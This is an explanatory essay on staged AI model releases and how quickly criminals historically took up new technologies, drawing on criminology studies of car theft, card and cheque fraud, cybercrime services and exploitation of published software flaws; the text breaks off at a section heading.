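# How quickly malicious actors exploit newly released AI models

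## What staged release assumes about malicious users

An artificial intelligence (AI) model can usually serve both honest and dishonest ends. A language model can draft letters for a charity or a swindler, and a model that finds software flaws can help both the people who maintain the software and those who attack it. For this reason, some developers withhold a model from the public, temporarily or permanently. Others use a staged release, in which they make the model available in steps, by size, capability or group of users, and watch for misuse between steps. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months of 2019. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and software infrastructure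 providers.

A decision to stage a release relies on a forecast of how people would misuse the model. Delaying the release is certain to leave honest users without the model for a time. How much harm the delay prevents depends on what criminals, harassers and hostile governments would have done with the model during that time, and how quickly.

### How a model reaches the public

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, so deciding how to release it is mostly deciding who gets the file. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the options into six levels, from systems that nobody outside the developer can use to systems published in full, with their training data and code. For misuse, the most important differences are between withholding, gated access and open weights.

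A withheld model stays with its developer, and outsiders learn of it only through an announcement, if at all. Under gated access, the model file also stays on the developer's servers, but chosen or monitored users can send the model requests. The developer keeps control of the safeguards against misuse: refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Users sometimes get past these with a jailbreak, an input that makes a model answer requests it should refuse. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the two terms because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data.

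Developers restrict access to different degrees. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. The general public got Fable 5, with filters that passed requests about hacking and biology to a weaker model, while a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. OpenAI likewise reserves unrestricted use of its models with hacking skills for vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A staged release can also widen access in steps. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a release in which trusted partners or the public first use the model on the developer's servers, and the developer releases the weights only if it is confident that little risk remains.

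A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but it cannot recall weights it has published. When the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended both models for every user, and it restored Fable 5 on July 1, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, repair safeguards, control access and withdraw the model. Users can remove the safeguards and pass copies on. Solaiman considers releasing the weights only to approved people a weak compromise, because they can share the file. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer had opened a hosted version.

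Withdrawing a hosted model stops further use, but it does not recover money already stolen or remove images already in circulation. Still, much of the appeal of caution is that a developer can end a delay at any time but cannot undo the publication of weights.

### Five assumptions behind a delay

A case for delay can rest on any of five assumptions, and few cases need them all.

1. *Offenders would use the model soon.* Holding a model back for six months pushes the start of its misuse back by up to six months, however slow offenders are. But if they need two years to take it up, the protection falls in the third year, by which time other models and other defences will have changed the picture. A delay prevents most when misuse would have begun at once.

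2. *They have the skill to.* A tool yields a working crime only in the hands of someone who can get past the skill barrier, the knowledge and practice that the crime still demands. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, separate harms that a public model enables "out of the box" from harms that take skilled adaptation. The related measure is uplift: how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than with the tools already at hand. An expert may gain little because the expert could manage anyway, and a novice may gain little because the remaining steps are still too hard.

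3. *Misuse during an early stage would be seen.* Staged release depends on this more than any other policy does, since the developer decides on each step by what came to light in the one before. A developer who simply withholds a model has no need of it.

4. *Defenders will use the time.* A defender head start is a period in which defenders can use a capability and attackers cannot. In software security, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, point out, an attacker has to find a flaw, turn it into a working attack and strike. A defender has to find the same flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and then wait for users to install it. Early access that stops at the first of those steps protects nobody.

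5. *No substitute arrives first.* A substitute is another available model or tool that gives offenders much the same capability. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that restriction delays only those who lack other routes to the capability, and the other routes include stealing the weights, training a copy on the model's answers, buying access through an intermediary and waiting for a foreign release.

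Recent evidence challenges the assumption about substitutes most visibly. In July 2026 AISI reported that the best open-weight models it had tested matched, on hacking tasks, closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A developer who plans to hold back such a capability for a year should therefore expect open-weight models to match it within that year. However, the newer figure rests on only two open models, each compared with closed models of similar performance, and AISI cautioned that the result does not predict whether later open models will match the large jumps in hacking skill that two closed models made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3, a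 Chinese model whose weights were about to be released, performed significantly below the most recent frontier models on hacking tasks.

### Why a quiet trial says little about slow offenders

Two of the assumptions conflict. If malicious users are slow to take up a new model, an early release does less immediate harm. But a trial period without incidents is then nearly worthless as evidence of safety, because malicious users would not yet have misused even a dangerous model.

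Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks a model has a 50% chance of eventually leading to serious misuse, and runs a three-month trial that would reveal any misuse during that time. Suppose also that, if the model is dangerous, the chance of the first offender appearing is the same each week until one does. If the first offender takes one month to appear on average, a dangerous model has only a 5% chance of getting through the trial without an incident, so a trial without an incident should lower the developer's estimate of danger from 50% to about 5%. If the average is two years, a dangerous model has an 88% chance of getting through, and the same result should lower the estimate only to 47%.

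Real trials are even less informative, since not all misuse comes to light. A stage open only to vetted partners excludes most of the people whose behaviour is in question, so a lack of misuse there reflects the vetting. A stage that offers only a smaller model may see little misuse because the model is too weak to be worth abusing. Developers who monitor public forums see the people who are least careful to avoid detection. Solaiman and colleagues warned that the lack of visible misuse of GPT-2 did not rule misuse out, since actors on the scale of a nation state are harder to monitor.

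A developer can reasonably release a model early because it assumes offenders are slow, or treat a quiet trial as reassuring because it assumes they are fast. It can't consistently assume both about the same offenders. If some offenders are fast and others are slow, a quiet trial is reassuring only about the fast ones.

### Four milestones

The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and offenders using it. Its length depends on what counts as "using it", which can mean at least four things. In a hypothetical example, a program that copies anyone's handwriting from a photograph is released in January. Four days later, a student forges a sick note with it, and a teacher notices. In August, a bank traces a forged cheque to the program. The following May, a website starts selling forged signatures to order. Four years after the release, bank investigators find that most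 of the forgeries they see were made with the program.

| Milestone | Reached when | Lag in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Someone tries to do harm with the technology, successfully or not | 4 days |
| First confirmed harm | An investigator, court or company ties a real victim's loss or injury to it | 7 months |
| Sale as a ready-made service | A seller offers the working capability to buyers who need not understand it | 16 months |
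| Routine use by many offenders | A large share of those who commit that kind of crime use it as a matter of course | 4 years |

The student started using the program within days of its release, but forgers in general still worked mostly by hand in the third year. An early news report of rapid adoption and a later criminology study finding little change could therefore both be accurate.

Much of the published disagreement over AI and crime arises because reports look at different milestones. Reports of fast adoption tend to start from an incident, an advertisement or a demonstration, which are all earlier milestones. Reports of slow adoption tend to come from researchers who study what most offenders do across a whole population. Hughes and colleagues studied discussions in the cybercrime underground and found little sign that language models had disrupted its technical side, which is a finding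 about routine use. They also describe how, in early 2026, people used the Grok image generator, with no special adaptation, to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. Both observations hold, but they concern different harms and different milestones.

Some claims lack evidence for the milestone they name. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) cites a report from MIT's Sloan School of Management which claimed that 80% of ransomware, software that locks a victim's data and demands payment, was AI-enabled. That claim was about routine use, and experienced security professionals quickly debunked it. The paper adds that the security industry has a record of using fear to sell its products, which is a reason to check which milestone a vendor means by "already".

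Research on diffusion, the spread of a new tool or method through a population over time, would predict the gap between the milestones. The sociologist Everett Rogers classes the first 2.5% of eventual users as innovators, the next 13.5% as early adopters and the next 34% as an early majority, with the rest coming later. Dupont and colleagues apply this scheme to cybercriminals. If a tool eventually has 10,000 users, the first attempt requires one person, while routine use requires the early majority, which starts with user 1,601. Rogers's percentages are only indicative, and a given tool may never spread beyond its innovators.

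The date from which the lag is measured can also vary. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, opened hosted access on July 16, 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, but it recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run them, as Commey notes. An offender without such equipment could download the model in July but may not be able to run it until much later. The first confirmed harm is usually dated to when someone discovered it, so the true lag may be shorter than the recorded one.

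### Who the malicious users are

Solaiman and colleagues divided malicious users into three tiers by skill and resources: unskilled and curious people, people able to build a spam tool, and highly skilled groups such as state-sponsored ones. Commey uses two classes, opportunists and sophisticated adversaries. Motive matters as well as skill when studying adoption, because it determines what a tool must do to be worth using.

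Curious individuals try a model because it is new, and they account for many first attempts but probably little of the lasting harm. Harassers want to hurt or humiliate a particular person, so they don't need profit or scale, only one easy tool that works the first time. Volume fraudsters make small gains from very large numbers of targets, and they will change their methods only if a model works better than the scripts, templates and cheap labour they already have. Organised crime groups can hire people with the skills they lack and divide up the work. States have patience and money, can build or steal their own model, and are the hardest to observe.

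A delay therefore affects some malicious users more than others. States and the richest criminal groups have the skill to exploit a withheld model, but they also have the best chance of finding a substitute. In Commey's analysis, opportunists with no substitute would gain nearly all of the new capability from a public release, but many of them may lack the skill to commit a crime with it. Withholding a model most hinders the people in between, who are skilled enough to use it and have no other way to get one like it. The number of such people varies with the kind of harm, because making humiliating images takes hardly any skill, while breaking into a company's network may take a good deal.

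### What the evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers all of these actors and milestones. Histories of earlier technologies show typical lags, but those tools spread under different conditions. Records of attacks on newly published software flaws give precise dates, but they reflect the pace of alert and able attackers. Forum posts show what ordinary cybercriminals try, buy and abandon. However, Hughes and colleagues did not study organised crime or states, and Dupont and colleagues excluded discussions of AI-generated pornography, where harassers might have appeared. Experiments with volunteers can measure uplift, but not the wish to commit a crime or the fear of arrest.

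Cases that police, developers and security firms uncover prove that a milestone has been passed, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody can count the hidden cases. Past releases show what followed a delay, but not what would have followed an immediate release. Mathematical models identify the quantities that determine the answer, but someone still has to measure them. Commey lists some that nobody has yet measured, including the time a sophisticated attacker needs to find a substitute and the number of attackers whom only a public release would enable.

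## How offenders took up earlier technologies

How long criminals took to exploit earlier technologies, such as cars, credit cards, colour copiers and the internet, is relevant to the assumption that offenders would soon use a newly released language model. Sociologists, criminologists and computer scientists explain that timing in different ways. A group of criminologists in Canada recorded in unusual detail how thieves and fraudsters there changed their methods between the 1970s and the 1990s.

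### How an innovation spreads

Everett Rogers developed his model of diffusion in the early 1960s, drawing on the *Laws of Imitation* by the French sociologist Gabriel Tarde. In the model, an innovation spreads over time because members of a social system tell one another about it through certain channels. At first none of them knows whether it is better than what they already have, so each must judge it by hearsay, trials and the example of others.

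As Dupont and colleagues summarise the model, a person takes five steps. For example, a thief who lives off stolen credit cards might hear of a small machine that makes counterfeit ones. In the *knowledge* step, the thief finds out that the machine exists and roughly what it does. In the *persuasion* step, the thief forms a good or bad opinion of it, often by talking to other thieves. In the *decision* step, the thief adopts or rejects it, usually after a trial. In the *implementation* step, the thief starts using it. In the *confirmation* step, the thief learns whether it is profitable, and either adapts it to the job or goes back to stealing cards. Use of the machine becomes routine only when a great many thieves have reached confirmation and kept using it.

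Five attributes of an innovation, as potential users perceive them, affect how quickly they adopt it:

- *relative advantage*, the benefit over the method they use now;
- *compatibility* with their needs and values;
- *complexity*, or how hard it is to understand and use;
- *triability*, the chance to experiment before committing;
- *observability*, how easily they can see it working for somebody else.

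Criminals have a harder time than lawful users trying out a new technology and observing how it works for others. A fraudster who tests a counterfeit card risks arrest on the first attempt, and a success that other criminals can see may also be visible to the police. *The Effects of Technology and Innovation on Society* (2013) also criticizes Rogers for paying little attention to how a community shapes these attributes. Whether a tool looks advantageous may depend on who recommends it.

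The share of eventual users who have adopted a technology follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Rogers divides these users into five groups by when they adopt. Innovators, early adopters and the early majority make up the first half, followed by the late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). Early adopters are opinion leaders, and the early majority waits for their verdict. The late majority adopts after seeing more evidence or under pressure from peers, while laggards distrust anything that disturbs their routine. Rogers derived the percentages by dividing a bell curve of adoption dates at the average, at one and two standard deviations before it, and at one standard deviation after it.

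A common equation for the S-curve assumes that non-users learn from users. If *N* people use a tool and *K* people eventually will, *N* grows at the rate *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*), where *r* measures how readily the tool passes from one person to the next. Suppose 10,000 offenders will eventually use a tool, starting with one, and the number of users at first doubles every two months. The tool then takes about 16 months to reach 250 users, the last of Rogers's innovators. It takes only about six more months to reach 1,600 users, the last of the early adopters, and another five to reach half of all eventual users. Someone who counted after a year would find 64 users and could not tell from that count whether the tool would spread widely.

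Such a process is difficult among criminals. Dupont and colleagues list a chronic lack of trust, a strong division of labour, short-lived projects and a constant need to give up efficiency for security. They also say that criminology has made little use of Rogers and has concentrated on why people turn to crime and why they stop. One exception they describe is a 2011 study by Panas and Ninni of illegal music downloading among university students. It found that personal communication had influenced 80% of those who took it up. That fits Rogers's emphasis on peers, although a student who copies songs risks much less by talking about it than a card forger does.

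### Crime harvests and the arms race

Many criminologists start by examining the product rather than the person who adopts it. Ken Pease coined the term "crime harvest" for a familiar sequence in which a company launches a product without thinking about crime, offenders exploit it, and the company then tries to add the security it left out. In *Future Imperfect*, Ekblom, then a researcher at the British Home Office, gives the mobile phone as an example. Ekblom also describes a borough where burglaries increased within weeks of the introduction of wheelie bins, because burglars had found uses for them. A new universal spanner, sold by mail order, defeated the unusually shaped bolts that had protected fittings in public buildings. A maths student cracked a satellite television company's security code and spread the procedure on the internet.

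These are anecdotes without places or dates, and they mix two kinds of technology that should have different lags between release and crime. Phones and satellite television are targets, and there is little to steal until many honest customers have bought them. The bin and the spanner are tools, which an offender can use as soon as he can get one, even if nobody else owns one. AI models are mostly tools, so the slow growth of crimes against new consumer products is a poor guide to how quickly offenders will exploit them.

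Ekblom describes the harvest as part of an arms race. When preventers block a method, offenders adapt, so knowledge of effective security becomes "a wasting asset" that preventers must keep renewing. Forecasts that extend past trends tend to miss the moments when someone spots a new opportunity, so Ekblom urges designers to "think thief" before they launch anything. Ekblom ranks anticipation as the best approach, followed by scanning for new threats and spreading the alert, and then by reacting after a harvest. A staged release is meant to combine the first two.

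McQuade, in *Technology-enabled Crime, Policing and Security*, describes most individuals in the arms race between criminals and police as conservative. Criminals experiment until they find a method that suits them and seems to keep them ahead of the police, and the successful ones are then reluctant to change their tools or techniques. Crime as a whole can still change, because a few enterprising offenders try something else and others learn from them. The new methods that police see every year may therefore come from a small minority of offenders.

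McQuade also sorts crimes by how familiar they are. Ordinary crimes have statutes, case law and police statistics. Adaptive crimes are ordinary ones committed with some technical variation, and prosecutors can usually deal with them under existing law. Truly new crimes are rare, and they may go unnoticed at first because investigators have no experience recognising them. This affects any measurement of the adoption lag, because a new crime enters the record late and an adaptive one may be counted as plain fraud or theft.

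### Cybercrime as a start-up company

An offender who has decided to adopt a method still has to make it profitable. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) treat each new cybercrime as a start-up and ask what infrastructure lets it begin, what barriers keep newcomers out, how it can scale up, what bottlenecks hold it back, why defenders fail to stop it and where its growth ends. They developed these six questions through case studies.

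Ransomware is one example, and *A "sophisticated attack"?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) supplies many of the details. Ransomware required, among other things, a way for victims to pay a stranger, which cryptocurrency provided, and websites whose location the police could not easily find. Few offenders can write the malicious program or break into a company, so the barriers to entry were high. Ransomware scaled up when skilled groups began to supply nearly everything as a service, including the program and storage for stolen data. Their customers had only to deliver the program, set the ransom, and collect and launder the money.

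The bottleneck was partly that victims who were willing to pay struggled with even the basic use of Bitcoin, and gangs ended up running customer service operations to help them. Defenders were weak because almost every computer system is insecure at some level, and because identifying an offender who takes a few simple precautions often costs the police more than they are ready to spend. The number of organisations with poor security and the money to pay sets an outer limit on how far the crime can grow. Collier and Clayton judge that cybercrime in general had largely stabilised by 2022, at around half of all crime committed for gain.

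Criminal start-ups also cannot raise venture capital to develop an idea or sell shares once it works, so they have to pay for new products out of profits. A post about the paper on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, likens this to running a technology company with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A gang will struggle to fund two years of experiments with an unproven tool. States can fund such work, which is one reason to expect their lags to differ from those of ordinary criminals.

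Anderson and colleagues suggest that their six questions may help to predict which new crimes will grow. Predicting this is harder than explaining past crimes, because anyone can name the decisive bottleneck once a crime has failed. The questions can help identify what might delay a crime's growth, but not how many months the delay would last. A tool that removes one barrier may leave another in place, in which case the crime grows no faster than before.

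### Why most offenders copy

Collier and Clayton argue that most cybercriminals invent little. In 2015 intruders stole customer data from the British internet provider TalkTalk, which described them as very smart criminals whose attacks were becoming more sophisticated. They turned out to be teenagers using a method that had existed since before they were born. In another case, in April 2020, a 17-year-old put up a fake copy of a gift voucher website, bought search adverts to bring in visitors and took £6,000 in a week. The police and the judge both called this fraud sophisticated, but Collier and Clayton consider it "run-of-the-mill".

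Collier and Clayton divide the people involved in cybercrime into groups by the work they do. At the top, states, universities and security companies do nearly all the research into new kinds of attack, which takes time, money and supportive colleagues. Criminals very rarely invent a genuinely new type. Below the researchers, skilled intruders work through a list of known methods. Tool builders package these methods for sale, usually with copied or bought code; their kits for stealing passwords through fake login pages had barely changed in 15 years. The people Collier and Clayton call entrepreneurs cause the largest share of direct, serious harm. They buy tools and services to use in scams, and succeed through marketing, persistence and the ability to spot a business model. The last group is beginners who can just about follow a guide.

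Offenders have an economic reason to copy methods rather than invent them. An inventor bears the cost of every failed attempt, and a new method must at first compete with old ones that already work well, a handicap known in studies of industry as the sailing ship effect. Criminal entrepreneurs therefore tend to wait until better tools and support services have reduced the skill a type of crime requires before they move into it. Most of the novel attacks that researchers publish are never used at scale, or take years to become practical for criminals.

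Yet copying can make the later stages of adoption very fast. Collier and Clayton describe the skill barrier as nonlinear, meaning that one person who gets over it can lower it for everybody else. Mirai, a program that hijacked poorly protected devices and used them to knock websites offline, spread this way after someone posted its source code on a hacking forum. The average offender's skill is therefore a bad predictor of when a crime will take off, and a better one is whether any skilled person has a reason to do the hard part for others.

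Criminologists commonly assume that new technology trickles down to most offenders through tools built by a small group of experts. Collier and Clayton broadly agree, but doubt that the most advanced techniques spread far. They also think individual offenders make little technical progress, and tend to stay in one niche and drift between crimes of similar difficulty. Their account draws on research into forums, markets and court cases, but its claims about proportions, such as the "tiny" number of real innovators, are expert judgements rather than counts.

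### Crime as a service

The arrival of a seller has often been the decisive change for offenders without skill. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues used interviews, forum posts and chat channels to study how the hacker underground moved from selling tools to renting out services. Customers of a service need no technical skill, because they pay for someone else's equipment to do the work instead of learning to use a tool themselves.

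Collier and Clayton describe three forms of cybercrime service. Some providers run a large technical system, such as a network of infected computers, and rent out its power. Others set up and maintain hard-to-use tools for their customers, as happened with programs that steal banking passwords. A third group provides general support through forums, web hosting and escrow, in which an intermediary holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. Collier and Clayton say that booters, which knock websites offline on request, were possibly the first tools to become a full service. By 2019, an attack like the one that disrupted a Labour Party website before the British general election cost a few pounds.

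Lusthaus (2025) describes cybercrime as an industry of coders, entrepreneurs, managers, street criminals and protectors, some of them organised much like firms. The examples are DarkSide and REvil, the groups behind the 2021 ransomware attacks on Colonial Pipeline and the software company Kaseya. Collier, Clayton and colleagues describe cybercrime's industrialisation as partial and improvised, and warn against reading it as organised crime in the usual sense.

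Ready-made services can bring in many offenders who would never have managed alone, but all of them then depend on a handful of administrators. The administrators' work is dull, consisting largely of maintaining servers, answering complaints and moving money, and few people in the criminal economy can do it well. The limited research so far indicates that a market is substantially disrupted when it loses those few, whether they are arrested or grow out of the work.

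### Cars, cards and cheques

Several of the historical studies use the idea of a crime script, which Cornish borrowed from cognitive science in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. A script describes a crime as a sequence of actions, from preparation to disposing of the proceeds. Scripts are useful for studying adoption because a new technology usually changes only one stage of a crime, and the offender still has to complete the others.

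Tremblay, Talon and Hurley (2001), in *Bodyswitching and related adaptations in the resale of stolen vehicles*, studied car theft in one Canadian province between 1974 and 1992, when the number of stolen vehicles that police never recovered kept growing. Body-switching, also called retagging or cloning, means passing off a stolen car as a different one. From police investigations of resale networks, the researchers concluded that the growth came from a kind of collective learning rather than any single invention. Offenders repeatedly altered their methods, and a broad enough mix of suitable people adopted the changes.

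Joyriders abandon cars after use, so the police tend to recover them, but cars that are resold or broken up for parts seldom reappear. In *Jockeys and joyriders*, Tremblay, Clermont and Cusson used the rates of recovered and unrecovered thefts in Quebec as separate measures of amateur and professional demand for stolen cars. They found that amateur demand had fallen substantially while professional demand rose. Total thefts alone would not have shown either change. For Canada as a whole, Statistics Canada's *Exploring the involvement of organized crime in motor vehicle theft* shows that thefts rose from 1984 to 1996 and then generally declined.

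Credit cards produced what Pease calls a crime harvest. A collection of crime prevention studies that includes work by Knutsson and Kuhlhorn reports that credit card sales doubled worldwide between 1988 and 1990, and that in 1990 MasterCard lost $240.8 million to fraud and Visa lost $355 million. Most of the offenders were probably responding to the new opportunity rather than switching from cheque fraud. The cards were a target, and fraud grew as more people carried them.

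In the early 1990s, manufacturers began selling compact machines for encoding and embossing cards, along with better photocopiers and printers. A wave of counterfeit card fraud followed between 1992 and 1994, which Mativat and Tremblay studied in Montreal in *Counterfeiting credit cards* (1997). They expected people who already committed fraud with stolen cards to switch to counterfeits, because the two crimes were closely related and drew on similar offenders, but on the whole these offenders did not switch. The difference in pay-off was too small to make it worthwhile, and many who wanted to take up the more sophisticated crime could not, mainly because they lacked the right connections, which ran along ethnic lines.

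Cheque forgers had access to colour copiers and scanners. The Christian Science Monitor's *High-Tech Fraud* reports that by 1991 printers were already making cheques that revealed the word "void" when copied, along with backgrounds too fine for a scanner to pick up. It also notes that amateurs often cashed forgeries that lacked even the perforated edge of a real cheque. In 1995 a company that monitored cheque fraud put the total at 500 million or more fraudulent cheques a year, costing over $10 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Keeping Forgery in Check*. The forgers' equipment ranged from new computer technology to an ordinary copying machine. The company had an interest in reporting large numbers, and its total does not separate forgers who used a computer from those who did not.

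| Technology and crime | Furthest milestone on record | Timing | Who took it up, and what held others back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelie bins in burglary | First confirmed harm | Within weeks of the bins' arrival | Local burglars; the bins took no skill and needed no supplier |
| Changes in the resale of stolen cars, one Canadian province | Use by many offenders | Built up over 18 years, 1974 to 1992 | Resale networks; somebody had to work out each alteration and find suitable partners |
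| Compact card-making machines, Montreal | Confirmed harm, without routine use by stolen-card offenders | Wave of 1992 to 1994, soon after the machines went on sale | People with the right connections; others gained little or could not get in |
| Copiers and computers in cheque forgery | Confirmed harm, possibly routine use | Countermeasures by 1991, large reported losses by 1995 | Amateurs and professionals; crude forgeries still worked |
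| Booters | Sale as a ready-made service, then routine use | A few pounds an attack by 2019 | Sellers first, then customers without skill; the services rely on a few administrators |

Historical cases rarely have a date for every milestone. Nobody records the day a forger first tries a photocopier, and a product such as the colour copier gets better and cheaper over years, so there is no obvious date to start counting from. The timings can distinguish weeks from decades, but not much finer differences.

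### How well the theory fits

Rogers's attributes partly explain what happened in Montreal. The machines offered stolen-card offenders little relative advantage, so most had no reason to change. A cheque forger whose crude work still passes at the till likewise gains little from a scanner. Complexity helps to explain a pattern that Collier and Clayton report in online crime. Criminals readily use encrypted messaging, which takes hardly any knowledge, although they tend to overestimate the protection it gives them. But sites selling drugs and cybercrime services on the ordinary web far outnumber those on the "darknet". The software for reaching the darknet is free and fairly easy to install, but even that small inconvenience puts off many customers.

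However, some offenders in Montreal reached the decision step and chose to adopt, but were shut out. Rogers's model can account for this, since it includes the structure of the social system, but its terms "innovators" and "laggards" suggest that late adopters are merely cautious. Anderson and colleagues' concept of barriers to entry describes the situation better. The distinction matters for predicting misuse because cautious offenders adopt once they see others succeed, whereas excluded ones stay out until somebody starts selling what they lack.

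The car thefts are also hard to fit to an S-curve, which follows one innovation through one population. Rogers allows for "re-invention", in which users adapt a method after adopting it, but thieves in the Canadian resale networks used a series of small innovations, each with its own short history, that together produced the growth in unrecovered cars. There may therefore be no single answer to how long thieves took to adopt body-switching, for example. The growth probably did not begin with a single release, and withholding any one tool probably would not have stopped it.

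In two of the cases, new methods also brought in additional crime, often by other people, instead of replacing the old methods. Mativat and Tremblay found no systematic switch from stolen to counterfeit cards, and the card fraud of the late 1980s mostly did not come out of cheque fraud. An analyst who surveys established offenders and finds them still working in the old way may therefore miss newcomers who never used it.

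### The methods nobody remembers

Historians of crime tend to write about methods that caught on, because police record crimes that happened, journalists report crime waves, and researchers study the crimes that police record. A fraudster who buys a machine, fails to make it work and resells it appears in none of these sources. Mativat and Tremblay's study is valuable partly because it records people who did not adopt a tool that was on sale and suited to their trade.

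The effect on estimates can be large. Suppose that criminals consider twenty new tools, that five become routine after an average of three years, and that the other fifteen come to nothing. Someone who collects only the well-known cases will find the five tools and an average lag of three years. Applying that figure to the next tool ignores the three in four chance that it never becomes routine. The fifteen failures have no lag to average in, so the estimate should give both the share of tools that became routine (a quarter) and the average lag for those tools (three years). Rogers's percentages have the same gap, because they divide up only the people who eventually adopt.

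A history based on press reports and sentencing remarks would also overstate how often criminals adopted new technology. Collier and Clayton point out that almost everyone involved in a cybercrime benefits from calling it advanced. Attackers gain status, victims escape blame, police can explain why they made no arrest, and security companies find customers. In US courts, the share of fraud cases judged to be sophisticated rose from 2.9% in 2005 to 11.7% in 2013. The legal scholar they cite attributes the rise to a falling standard for sophistication rather than cleverer fraud, since technology had made once-difficult methods easy.

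A few early adoptions are also missing from the record, because the unfamiliar crimes that McQuade describes can go unrecognised for a time and a method that works perfectly may never come to light. These omissions make the recorded lags too long, while the forgotten failures make adoption look too common. The two errors affect different measurements, so they do not cancel out.

### Whether software spreads faster

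Cars, embossing machines and photocopiers are arguably poor precedents for software, because each buyer needs a machine that has to be made, shipped, paid for and hidden. A program can be copied in seconds at no cost, without meeting the supplier. Ekblom wrote early on that electronic communication was spreading each move and counter-move in the arms race "ever more rapidly and efficiently". The satellite television code and the Mirai source code both spread this way.

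In the S-curve equation, easier copying raises *r*, the speed at which a method passes between people. If the number of users doubles every month instead of every two months, the hypothetical tool with 10,000 eventual users reaches its 250th user after eight months instead of 16. But easier copying does not necessarily change *K*, the number of people who will ever use the tool, because that depends on whether the tool beats the existing method and on what else the crime requires.

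The evidence from cybercrime fits this division. Phishing kits are cheap software that spreads easily, yet they hardly changed for 15 years because the old ones still worked. Ransomware gangs could copy their program without limit but still had to coach victims through a payment. Downloading software does not speed up selling stolen goods, laundering money or finding partners who will not cheat. The 18-year figure for the Canadian car thieves should therefore not be applied to software, although the obstacles they met, such as finding suitable partners, often apply there too.

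Where such obstacles are absent, software can spread faster than any physical tool has. Harassers have no proceeds to launder and need no partners, and Collier and Clayton observe that many of the most harmful online offences, including those tied to domestic abuse and stalking, take the least technical skill. Offenders can also move quickly when widely used software has a flaw that is trivial to exploit. After researchers disclosed Heartbleed in 2014 and Log4Shell in 2021, attackers needed perhaps only a few hours to compromise very large numbers of systems.

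## How soon attackers use newly published software flaws

Heartbleed and Log4Shell were unusual, because attackers leave most published flaws alone. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), which draws on the security company's own data, lists confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, about 0.8% of those disclosed. Still, software flaws provide the best measurements of how soon criminals use a capability after it becomes public, because public databases date each disclosure and security companies log attacks on millions of machines. A published flaw also resembles an open-weight model in that anyone can try to use it from a known day onwards and nobody can take it back.

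### Zero-days and n-days

A flaw, or *vulnerability*, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. *Disclosure* makes the flaw public, usually through a numbered entry in a catalogue such as the US government's National Vulnerability Database. A *patch* repairs the flaw, but it protects a machine only after somebody installs it. An *exploit* is a working attack on the flaw, which somebody has to build because knowing that a flaw exists is rarely enough to attack it.

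An attack that uses a flaw before it is disclosed is a *zero-day*, and one that uses it afterwards is an *n-day*. Some analysts count from the patch instead of the disclosure. The patch often comes out with the disclosure but can arrive weeks later, so the measured lag depends on which date is used.

### Why an attacker keeps an old exploit

*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) assumes that attackers avoid unnecessary work, whereas much security advice assumes that they will sooner or later use any flaw they can. The paper models mass attackers, who want to compromise as many machines as possible and do not care whose. Such an attacker must spend a lot of work or money upfront to build or buy a new exploit, but very little to keep an old one going. The old exploit earns less over time as owners patch their machines, and the attacker has to decide when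 to replace it.

Allodi and Massacci, in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, an earlier version of the work, give the condition for switching in its simplest form. The attacker compares what each exploit would earn from now on, and switches when

*n*(new) × *r* − *c* > *n*(old) × *r*,

where *n* is the number of machines on which an exploit works, *r* is the revenue per machine and *c* is the cost of the new exploit. The attacker has already paid for the old one, so its cost drops out. Suppose an old exploit works on 100,000 machines worth $1 each, and a new one would work on 120,000 but costs $40,000 to build. Switching would bring in $80,000 instead of $100,000, so the attacker keeps the old exploit until patching has cut its reach below 80,000 machines. If the new exploit cost only $10,000, the attacker would switch at once.

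The 2021 version works out how long the attacker waits:

*T* = (1/δ) × ln[*C*/*r* − *M* × δ/(λ + δ)].

*C* is the fixed cost, so *C*/*r* is the number of machines the attacker must compromise to recover it. *M* is the number of machines that only the new exploit could compromise, λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ is the attacker's discount rate, or impatience for money. The attacker waits longer if the exploit costs more, and less time if *M* or the revenue per machine is higher. If the term in brackets is 1 or less, the attacker has no reason to wait.

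The model gives three predictions about mass attackers:

1. They use only one exploit per version of a program, because a second would open up hardly any new machines.
2. They prefer flaws that are easy to exploit reliably, because those cost less.
3. They are slow to take up new flaws. With ordinary discount rates, the wait comes to more than 100 days.

Traditional security advice assumes that attackers exploit every vulnerability, which is the special case where developing an exploit has no fixed cost. If AI can write exploits cheaply, this case is no longer purely theoretical.

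### The test on two million attacks
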